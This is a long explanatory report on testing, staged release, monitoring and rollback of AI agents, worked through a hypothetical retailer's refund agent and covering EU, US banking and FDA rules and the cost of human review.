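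That is the main evidence that the pilot works, but it is limited. The formula is simple bookkeeping, so it must give the right sign when applied to the same runs that supplied its numbers. The real test is whether a pilot predicts later runs, which Vasudev and colleagues checked only within ALFWorld. They warn that estimates from one kind of task probably won't carry over to another.

A pilot of 50 tasks would also be too small to prove that a critic helps the retailer's agent. At a 2% failure rate, it would contain about one failure, too few to estimate how often the critic corrects failures. The pilot could still reveal serious harm. If the critic caused five of the 49 otherwise successful runs to fail, correcting every original failure would not make up for it. The retailer should first run the agent twice on the same tasks without the critic to see how many results change by chance.

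### From live failures to new tests

A live failure makes a useful test case because it has already happened in use. When the retailer finds one, it can save the customer's message, the order and policy as they were at the time, and the decision the agent should have made. It should confirm that the current version still fails the case, repair the fault, and check that the new version passes. The case then stays in the test set to catch any later change that brings the fault back. Adding a few variants with different amounts and wording makes a repair that fixes only the original case less likely to pass.

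Rao and colleagues recommend using findings from live use to update the tests run before release. Anthropic did this after one of its 2025 faults occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, adding a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

Faults still reached users in spring 2026. They came from the settings, memory handling and instructions of Claude Code, whereas the 2025 faults were in the systems that run the models. The memory bug went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Several weeks of testing had shown no problem with the instruction to write shorter replies, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

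The retailer can estimate how much its collection of past failures leaves out. The Good-Turing estimate, a method from statistics, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total failures seen

If the retailer has recorded 60 failures and 12 kinds have occurred only once, about 20% of future failures will be of kinds it hasn't seen. This estimate assumes the agent and its work stay the same. A new language model or a new type of request can cause failures that past records couldn't have included.

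The estimate also covers only failures that somebody notices. If the retailer builds its tests from complaints, they will include many wrongful refusals and few overpayments, and each new version will get better at avoiding complaints. So the retailer should also add the mistakes that graders find in the random sample. For faults that haven't happened yet, it can ask staff to work through the agent's steps and write tests for what could go wrong at each one, such as an order that appears twice or a policy that changes while a case is open.

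## Staged release and rollback

No collection of past failures contains every future one, so a careful company releases a new version in stages and keeps a way back. The retailer could take version B through these:

| Stage | New evidence | Who may suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Version B's decisions, speed and cost on today's requests | Nobody, if version B can't pay, send or change anything |
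| Canary release | Customers' reactions and the effects of real payments | A small share of customers |
| Wider release | Rarer faults, smaller differences and results for each group of customers | Most or all customers |
| Withdrawal | Whether the problem stops once version B has gone | Customers who wait longer if staff take over |

### Shadow running

Shadow running is the same idea as a dark launch. Version B works on copies of live requests, and the retailer records version B's decisions but doesn't act on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses in clinical software, because it lets a company check accuracy without putting patients at risk.

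Shadow running uses current requests and order data, unlike a replay of old logs. Version B can also run on the servers it will use after release, which should remove much of the environment error that spoiled some of OpenAI's forecasts. But as in a replay, customers respond only to version A's messages.

A shadow copy can still do damage if it shares live systems. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that copied traffic can distort speed measurements when both versions use the same cache, and that artificial traffic in a billing system might charge real customers. The retailer therefore needs to use a dummy payment tool and a saved copy of each order, as it would for a replay, and should give version B read-only access to everything else.

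*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that shadow running, or having a person approve each action, may suit agents that change records better than going straight to live use. With approval, version B would draft the refund and the reply, and a member of staff would accept or correct them. The retailer would learn how often staff disagree with version B and how customers respond to its messages. Busy staff may approve bad drafts, though, so someone should check a sample separately.

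### Canary release and the number of failures

By giving a new version only a small share of traffic, a canary release limits the harm that a faulty one can do before the company withdraws it:

failures = failure rate × cases per day × (days to detect + days to revert)

Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a day, and a faulty version raises its failure rate from 0.5% to 1%. As in the telemetry example, the company needs about 1,600 graded cases to detect the rise, which takes eight days at 200 a day. At full release, the faulty version would produce about 800 failures in that time, even if the company reverts as soon as it detects the rise. With a canary on 5% of traffic, the faulty version would handle only 500 cases a day. By grading all of them, the company would reach 1,600 in just over three days, after about 16 failures.

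The company grades 1,600 cases either way and finds about 16 failures among them. At full release, the other 784 failures happen in cases that nobody checks. The canary helps because it keeps the new version away from customers whose cases the company can't grade. If the company could still grade only 200 cases a day, a canary on 2% of traffic would take eight days but would still cause only about 16 failures. A canary also limits the harm from a slow rollback, since an extra day would add 100 failures at full release but only five on the 5% canary. In all these examples, the old version would have caused half of the failures anyway.

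The retailer has about 1,670 requests a day, so a 5% canary would take 19 days to reach 1,600 requests. A 20% canary would take five days without causing more failures, if the retailer could grade about 330 cases a day.

Like A/B tests, canaries are poor at finding rare faults. If version B pays the wrong person once in 10,000 requests, a canary of 1,600 requests has only a 15% chance of including such a payment. Some faults, such as disputed payments, may also appear only after the canary has ended. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* treats the canary as a screen for acute problems, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and suggests running it for a few hours to a day.

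Evidence of how many incidents canaries prevent is limited. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report that the navigation company Waze estimated canaries could prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, but this estimate is for conventional software. A wrong refund decision by an AI agent may cause no software error, so canaries could prevent a smaller share of incidents with agents unless somebody grades the decisions.

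The retailer should assign traffic to the canary by customer, not by request. Otherwise version B might promise a customer something, and version A might answer the next message. Some of version B's mistakes would then appear in version A's results.

### Wider release

A canary release with no severe failures doesn't justify moving straight to all traffic. If none occur in 1,600 cases, the true rate could still be almost 0.2%. For the company with 10,000 cases a day, that would mean up to 19 severe failures a day at full release, compared with about five at 25% of traffic. Spotify describes stages of 10%, 50% and 100% after the canary, and the larger samples in these stages allow finer comparisons.

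Until the last stage, some customers should stay on version A so that the retailer can compare the two versions over the same days. But this comparison covers only that week's conditions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) therefore treats the length of the comparison and the margin for rollback as settings to test by experiment. The retailer could try different settings on records of past releases to see which would have caught the bad releases soonest.

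### Setting a rollback trigger

A rollback trigger is a rule, written before release, for when to stop. The retailer has to choose what to measure, how bad the result must be, over what period, and who acts on it.

A canary release must be measured separately from the version already in use. In Google's example, a canary on 5% of traffic fails 20% of requests, but the error rate for the whole service is 1%, which might look like ordinary noise. The measurement period must also fall within the canary release. An errors-per-hour figure for a 30-minute canary would include errors from before it began.

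For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests triggers such as alerts about leaked data and unusual patterns of tool calls. Adding more triggers makes false alarms more likely. Google recommends perhaps a dozen metrics at most. Even with 12 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of good versions would set off at least one false alarm.

The rollback threshold needs to allow for chance variation. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* proposes exposing 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours and rolling back if pass rates or user satisfaction decline. Taken literally, that rule would reject about half of the versions exactly as good as the old one, since a noisy measurement is as likely to fall as to rise. For the retailer, the test would also cover only about 80 to 330 requests.

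With 1,600 graded canary cases, the choice of threshold looks like this:

| Failures that trigger rollback | False alarm if the true rate is still 0.5% | Detection if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | 18% | 92% |
| 13 or more | 6% | 81% |
| 16 or more | 1% | 53% |

A false alarm delays a good version and takes up engineers' time, while a missed fault reaches all users. If one in five new versions doubles the failure rate and the rest leave it unchanged, lowering the trigger from 13 to 11 is worthwhile when a missed fault does more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm. A fault that sends refunds to the wrong person probably does that much harm, but one that makes the wording clumsy probably doesn't.

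A staged release also needs a faster rule for stopping a badly broken version. The company with 500 canary cases a day could stop the release if four of the first 50 fail. If grading keeps up, it would have those results in less than two and a half hours. A version that fails 20% of the time would almost certainly trigger the rule, while one with the normal 0.5% failure rate would trigger it in about one of every 8,000 releases. The retailer could stop version B immediately after a single payment to the wrong account.

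*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also requires an explicit authority to stop the canary. If the only person with that authority is asleep for eight hours, a version that fails 20% of cases will cause about 670 failures at full release. Software should therefore pause the new version automatically when it breaks a clear rule, and a named person can decide later whether to resume. The paper also lists what to record, including exact identifiers for both versions, the number of cases exposed, the readings, the reason for the rollback and any steps to repair the damage.

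### What rollback cannot undo

Returning to version A changes what happens to the next customer. It does nothing about what version B has already done:

| Version B's mistake | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the wrong account | Ask for the money back | The recipient has spent it |
| Promises a refund that the policy forbids | Send a correction | The retailer has to honour the promise |
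| Marks an unreturned item as returned | Restore the old record | The shop has sold stock it doesn't have |
| Sends one customer another's address | Warn the person affected | The recipient still has the address |

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after flying. According to SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?*, he took the airline to court and won a refund. Air Canada removed the chatbot shortly afterwards, but that could not undo the promise.

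A company can plan a remedy for each action in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adapts the saga pattern, an older database technique that pairs each step of a long transaction with a compensating action to reverse its effect. The paper sorts actions by whether the company can reverse their effects fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. The retailer might let the agent change an order's status on its own but require a person's approval for a large payment.

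This kind of recovery seems to be uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that undoing outside effects such as payments or deletions was the rarest form of rollback. Most of the systems surveyed couldn't trace which decisions had relied on a faulty record. If the refund agent used an outdated returns policy for a week, the retailer would need such a trace to find the customers who had been treated wrongly.

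Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a task's progress, let an agent resume a failed task where it stopped. *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a software company's co-founder, gives the example of an agent that fails at step nine of ten and, with checkpoints, doesn't have to repeat the first eight.

But restoring a checkpoint can repeat an action in the outside world. Suppose the agent saves its progress, pays $40 and then crashes. When it resumes from the checkpoint, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that prevent this by logging the actions that have taken effect. Another defence is to make repeated calls harmless. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, 2026) require this of every action tool at Nubank, a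 financial company, because language models may retry a call after an unclear result. The retailer could give each refund a unique number and have the payment system ignore a second request with the same number.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting part of a conversation does not undo file changes or messages already sent, and that a full rollback must also remove unfinished entries from the agent's stored memory. If version B has noted that a customer qualifies for a refund, version A might read the note after the rollback and issue the refund.

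The same paper cites research in which holding external actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. For example, the retailer could hold payments for a day and run its fixed checks in the meantime. The delay would help less without the checks. If the company in the earlier example took eight days to notice a fault at full release, a one-day hold would let it cancel only the last 100 of the 800 wrong decisions.

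### When the old version has gone

Rollback also requires an old version that still works, and "version" here means the whole configuration, as it does in testing. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) notes that a model may depend on a particular search index or way of preparing data, and *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also lists permissions and approval rules. If the retailer restored version A's language model but left version B's instructions in place, it would be running an untested combination.

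The retailer can keep its own files, but it usually rents the language model. OpenAI gives customers notice before it retires a model, and after the shutdown date they can no longer use it through the standard service. According to a table in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026, and the recommended replacement is GPT-5.5. A company that uses that version as its fallback should put a replacement through the release gate before then. Otherwise, its only fallback will be to hand the work to people. If a clerk can handle 60 requests a day, the retailer would need 28 clerks.

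A supplier may also alter a model without changing its name. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent identical requests to OpenAI models for two months and recorded the code that OpenAI returns with each answer to identify the system behind it. Four models with fixed dates in their names, which customers tend to treat as unchanging, each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. The system behind each name therefore kept changing, though some of the changes may not have affected the answers.

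A hosted model's answers can show whether the model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and tracked the probabilities each model assigned to the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year. Only some suppliers reveal these probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without them. It finds prompts whose answers shift sharply after even a tiny change in the model.

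Neither method can show whether refund decisions have become worse. An alarm would be a reason for the retailer to rerun its own tests on both the live version and the fallback. If the fallback has changed since its last test, the retailer can't assume that returning to it will help.

### Sinch's survey of withdrawn agents

Withdrawal appears to be common. The 74% and 81% withdrawal rates mentioned earlier come from Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), which reports a January 2026 survey of 2,527 decision-makers at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Both rates cover only organizations with a live customer communications agent, and they count only withdrawals caused by what Sinch calls a governance failure. The 81% applies to organizations that described their own controls as fully mature. Only 62% of the full sample had a live agent, so the 74% amounts to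 about 46% of everyone surveyed.

Exposure of personal data was the most common reason for rolling back or shutting down an agent, cited by 31% of organizations with live agents. Rollback can't undo that exposure. The survey question doesn't distinguish a ten-minute return to an earlier version from a permanent shutdown, and it doesn't cover how many agents each organization had run or for how long.

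The most mature teams don't withdraw fewer agents than others, possibly because they see failures sooner. In a Sinch press release (2026), the company's product chief, Daniel Morris, takes the same pattern as evidence that governance isn't the fix.

Either reading could explain the survey results, because a withdrawal requires both a failure and someone who notices it. Suppose 90% of organizations with weak controls have a serious failure, and 80% of those notice it and withdraw the agent. The withdrawal rate is then 72%. If strong controls cut failures to 85% but raise detection to 95%, the rate is 81%, even though fewer organizations have had a failure. The rate would be almost the same, 80%, if detection stayed at 80% and every organization with strong controls had a serious failure.

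Organizations with mature controls may also run more agents and so have more chances to fail. Sinch reports that in financial services, the organizations with the strongest controls were also furthest along in deployment. The survey covered past withdrawals but current maturity, so some organizations may have built their controls after a withdrawal. Better detection is a plausible explanation, but Sinch gives no detection times to support it.

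Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, commissioned the survey, although an outside panel supplied the respondents. In its press release, Sinch says that satisfaction with such infrastructure was the strongest predictor of successful deployment. That conclusion deserves more suspicion than the withdrawal rate, which doesn't obviously favour one supplier over another. To find out whether its controls prevent failures or only reveal them, a company would have to track failures per 10,000 cases and how long they take to detect, with the same level of grading before and after it adds each control.

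## Laws and supervisory rules that require testing, monitoring and withdrawal

So far, the retailer has chosen its own tests, live checks and rollback triggers. Lawmakers and supervisors have begun to make some of those choices for AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a diagnosis. Some of their rules are laws with fines, and others are guidance that a company can depart from without penalty. Few require anyone to check whether the test results predicted what happened later.

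### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main testing requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include standalone software for tasks such as screening job applicants and scoring people's credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The Act binds providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. It also covers providers outside the EU that sell there, as the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

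Refund handling is not on the high-risk list, so the retailer's duties are light. If it built the agent itself, it must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. According to Data Protection Report (2026), providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The retailer would face the heavier duties for high-risk systems if it used AI to rank job applicants.

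The heavier duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Those for standalone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the rules for classifying systems and most of the duties. The articles on post-market monitoring and incident reports are in a later chapter, but they cover only high-risk systems, so they presumably have little effect until the classification rules apply.

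| Stage | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions | Assign trained people to oversee the system |
| In use | Build in automatic logging, and collect and analyse data on live performance | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
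| After a serious incident | Report it to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities |
| When something is wrong | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Suspend use if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights |

Suppose the provider of a hiring tool requires it to agree with experienced recruiters in at least 88% of test cases. The tool reaches 90%, and the provider puts that figure in the instructions. If agreement later falls to 75% in live use, the provider's monitoring should detect it. If the tool then no longer met the Act's requirements, the provider would have to correct it or take it off the market. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so the provider chose both the measure and the 88% threshold. For most standalone systems, the provider also assesses its own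 compliance, without an outside inspector.

A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Data Protection Report notes that national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but that enforcement can start only once a country has set up its authority.

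### US bank guidance after SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in 2011, and it was the main US guidance on testing banks' models for 15 years. The agencies called it guidance, but in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule that Congress should have had the chance to review.

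On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes validation as generally taking place before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. After release, the bank should check whether changes in its products, customers or markets have made the model less accurate, and adjust or rebuild the model if necessary. The same principles apply to models the bank buys from a supplier.

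None of this is legally required. The agencies say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against a bank that breaks a law or manages its models so badly that the practice is unsafe.

The new guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a bank's statistical model for predicting loan defaults, but not an agent that uses a language model to refund card charges. The agencies expect banks to handle such systems through their general risk management. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still address the risks.

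In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess AI systems. Following an executive order, it calls them "super intelligence", but the term covers everything that US law previously defined as artificial intelligence, including ordinary customer service agents. The framework bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong, so a simple agent that can start payments could need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

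Under the OCC's framework, as two law firms summarize it, one validation before release may not be enough if a supplier can change the model or if the same input can produce different outputs (Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking*, 2026). Monitoring may cover rare harmful events as well as average performance, and banks may test how they would suspend an important system and recover from its mistakes (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

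The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against its framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But US regulators are asking how banks monitor their AI agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank that had no answers would probably attract closer attention, even though no rule specifically requires a shutdown switch.

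### Outcomes analysis in bank models

Both the old and the new bank guidance include outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened later. For a model that predicts loan defaults, a bank would save each prediction when it makes the loan, wait until the period the prediction covers ends, and compare the expected number of defaults with the actual number. The bank should also decide beforehand how large a gap requires action. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), an examination module that predates the new guidance, mentions accuracy targets and required action when performance deteriorates.

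For example, a bank might get these results after a year:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 55 | 1.8% |
| Medium | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | 45 | 3% |
| High | 500 | 10% | 50 | 25 | 5% |
| Total | 5,000 | 2.5% | 125 | 125 | 2.5% |

The model predicted the total number of defaults exactly and ranked the three groups correctly. But low-risk borrowers defaulted almost twice as often as it predicted, so the bank probably charged them too little interest. If defaults were independent, 55 or more would occur in this group by chance less than once in 10,000 years. In practice, a recession can cause many borrowers to default together, so the bank would have to look for such a cause before concluding that the model was wrong.

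Unlike a model that forecasts defaults, a refund agent makes decisions, so the retailer's equivalent is to compare the agent's predicted error rate with its error rate in live use.

Regulators have attached automatic consequences to one check of this kind. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out a back-test for banks' forecasts of trading losses, and US regulators included it in their capital rules. Each day, a bank calculates a loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, it should therefore exceed the forecast on two or three. More frequent misses raise the multiplier that helps determine how much capital the bank must hold:

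| Days with a loss above the forecast | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4 |

A bank with poor forecasts therefore usually has to hold more capital, which costs it money. The test still produces errors because a year provides only 250 daily results. If they are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more misses, and a model that misses twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of four or fewer.

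### Change-control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, including software that looks for disease in scans. A major change to a device usually requires another review, which is a problem for AI software because developers may want to retrain it often. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

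FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI device have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain stroke-detection software on images from a new scanner. Its plan might name the test images, require the new version to detect at least 92% of strokes, and rule out any increase in false alarms. If the new version meets these conditions, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it detects only 91% of strokes, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

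This evaluation is binding, and the manufacturer can't change the pass mark without persuading the FDA, even if the team decides after seeing the result that 90% would have been enough. If the manufacturer makes a major change outside the plan without a new review, it is selling the device illegally, and the government can seek fines, seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale.

The guidance also recommends that plans cover monitoring in real use and how the manufacturer will notify users if the device doesn't work as intended. Under separate rules, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, or five working days if they must act urgently to prevent serious harm. The FDA can order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm.

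### Which rules check the forecast

| Rule | Evidence before use | Comparison with live results |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Tests against thresholds that the provider sets | The provider must analyse live performance, but the Act sets no limit on how far it may fall below the stated accuracy |
| US bank model guidance | Validation, generally before first use | Outcomes analysis, but the guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative AI and agents |
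| Trading-loss back-test | The bank's forecast for each day | Compulsory, and too many misses raise the capital requirement |
| FDA change-control plan | Tests that the FDA approved in advance | Depends on the monitoring in the plan |

Only the trading-loss rules both require banks to compare forecasts directly with results and set a fixed penalty for inaccurate forecasts. Trading forecasts are unusually easy to check because a bank knows its profit or loss by the next day. Lawmakers could not simply copy this test for hiring tools, because a company may wait a year to learn whether a new employee is any good and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

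The AI Act already requires providers to state their system's accuracy and collect data on its performance in use. If it also required them to report accuracy in testing and in use on the same measure, comparing the two would show whether the tests had been too optimistic, at least for cases in which someone learns the right answer.

### Voluntary standards and contracts

For most companies that use AI for customer service or invoices, testing requirements come from standards and contracts rather than AI laws. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, suggests testing systems before deployment under conditions similar to expected use, practising the response to incidents, and measuring how long the response takes. This description is based on the copy on myctrl.tools, a website that compares such standards.

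A voluntary standard can be worded like a law. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, lists pre-deployment testing as "mandatory" every 12 months, according to myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing*. The standard requires this testing, and records of the results and approvals, only from companies that want to meet it.

*The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, advises banks to write an agent's permitted actions into the supplier's contract in testable terms. For example, a contract could allow a customer service agent to answer questions about accounts but not to waive fees or issue refunds. If the agent broke these limits, the bank could use whatever remedies the contract gave it. The OCC doesn't require such clauses, so they bind only the companies that agree to them.

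The retailer could use a contract to get evidence it can't collect itself. It could require the supplier of its language model to give notice of any change, keep the old version available for 90 days and report known faults. A small retailer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, which is one argument for putting them in law.

### The case for binding requirements

Many companies test too little when the choice is theirs. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no test set. Even companies that test thoroughly may not act on warnings. OpenAI released its April 2025 update although some testers were uneasy. A legal requirement would give an employee who wanted to delay a release a stronger case, but it would not necessarily have prevented either of these problems.

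Common rules could also make evidence easier to compare. Seven misses on the trading-loss test mean the same thing at every bank, but without a common test, a hiring tool that is "88% accurate" may have passed an easier test than one that scored 80%. Compulsory incident reports would add cases that companies now don't disclose. The AI Act provides for a register of most standalone high-risk systems, so authorities could eventually compare the number of incidents with the number of systems in use, which published accounts of failures don't allow.

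FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged US bank regulators to reverse policies that limit examiners' powers, arguing that these policies leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.

Evidence from New York City suggests that a legal duty to test isn't enough without clear scope and enforcement. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and they must publish a summary. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law.

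### The case against

Companies may design a product to pass a compulsory test without improving it much in use. European car makers had to measure each model's carbon dioxide emissions in a standard laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that real-world emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and about 42% in 2015, so the test had become a worse predictor. Providers under the AI Act will have even more freedom than the car makers had, because they can choose their own metrics and thresholds.

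Even when forecasts are checked against results, companies can protect themselves by forecasting cautiously. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, studied 7,354 trading days at six Canadian banks. Accurate forecasts would have produced about 74 days with losses above the forecast, but there were only two. A retailer that had to answer only for underestimates could likewise predict a 5% error rate when it expected 2%. A good rule would therefore cover overestimates as well as underestimates.

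Cost is another objection. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission made this estimate for its own proposal, before any company had complied, so actual costs could be quite different.

Broad rules can also lead companies to spend money on the wrong risks. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, US regulators found that banks often treated the agencies' non-binding 2023 guidance on outside suppliers as fixed requirements and applied heightened oversight regardless of risk. The agencies have proposed a replacement that ties the level of oversight more closely to each supplier's risk.

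Rules also change much more slowly than AI systems. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years, and the agencies left the newest kinds of AI out of its replacement. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards, guidelines and national authorities were not all in place, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains. The OCC expects to update its examiner framework regularly, which is easier because the framework is not binding.

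A law that lists particular tests is especially likely to go out of date as the technology changes. It would need fewer updates if it instead required companies to record a forecast before release, measure the result afterwards and explain any large difference, because those steps would stay the same.

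## Setting the level of reliance from the evidence

Even a company that follows every rule still has to decide how much a system may do once it has passed its tests. For each kind of refund, the retailer can choose one of four levels of reliance:

- No use: staff handle the request without AI.
- Advice: a clerk makes the decision after seeing version B's suggestion.
- Action after approval: version B prepares the refund and the reply, and a clerk accepts or rejects them.
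- Action without review: version B pays or refuses on its own.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar scale for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The scale runs from research only to full automation of a named set of documents. Most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed stop for human input within ten steps, but many companies in VentureBeat's surveys are moving towards allowing changes without review.

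Suppose a wrong decision costs the retailer $400 on average. A clerk working alone costs $6 per case and gets 1% of cases wrong, so the expected cost is $10 per case. Checking a refund that version B has prepared costs $3, and clerks catch 70% of version B's mistakes. With version B's advice, a clerk's time costs $5 per case, and the clerk gets 0.7%, 0.8%, 1.1% or 1.6% of cases wrong in the four rows below, depending on how good the advice is.

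| Version B's failure rate | No use | Advice | Action after approval | Action without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $10.00 | $7.80 | $3.72 | $2.40 |
| 1.2% | $10.00 | $8.20 | $4.44 | $4.80 |
| 6% | $10.00 | $9.40 | $10.20 | $24.00 |
| 12% | $10.00 | $11.40 | $17.40 | $48.00 |

As version B gets worse, the cheapest level of reliance moves from letting it act without review to not using it. The figures for using it to advise clerks are the hardest to know in advance, because they depend on how clerks react to its suggestions.

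### When review pays

The choice between the last two columns follows a simple rule. Let p be the failure probability, h the share of failures a reviewer catches, L the loss per failure and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss per case is p × L. With review, the retailer pays c and still suffers the failures that the reviewer misses, for a total of c + p × (1 − h) × L. Review is cheaper when:

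p × h × L > c

With h = 0.7, L = $400 and c = $3, the break-even failure rate is 3 ÷ 280, or about 1.1%. If version B's estimated failure rate from offline tests is 0.6%, a review would save $1.68 on average and cost $3, so the retailer should let version B act alone. But if the live rate is more than about 1.8 times the estimate, a review is worth its cost. At twice the estimate, for example, it saves $3.36 on average. The median error of OpenAI's replay forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a live rate 1.8 times the estimate would not be surprising.

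The same rule gives the cutoff for small refunds. If the loss from a mistake is about equal to the refund, the retailer should review refunds above c ÷ (p × h). This cutoff is about $710 at a failure rate of 0.6% and $360 at 1.2%.

Lonkar derives an equivalent rule from the chance that a result is still wrong after review. That version can also account for mistakes that reviewers introduce. If clerks wrongly change 0.5% of correct decisions, and those changes also cost $400 each, the break-even failure rate rises from 1.1% to 1.8%.

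The cost of a review depends partly on how the agent presents its work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, the cost of checking AI output limits deployment, rather than how often the system is wrong. It suggests asking suppliers whether a system can detect its own errors and whether users can trace its citations. If version B displayed the order, the photograph of the damage and the exact policy clause side by side, a check might cost $1 instead of $3. Review would then save more than it costs at any failure rate above 0.36%, including the estimated 0.6%.

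Checking a draft also does more harm when other cases are waiting, because it delays them. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose reviewers check a draft only if it seems risky enough. In one example, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue. The lowest risk that justifies a check then rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so reviewers approve more doubtful drafts without checking them just as more of them arrive. This is a theoretical result, but the retailer could easily face the same problem in December. Before the busy season, it could hire extra reviewers or lower the limit on what version B may pay without review.

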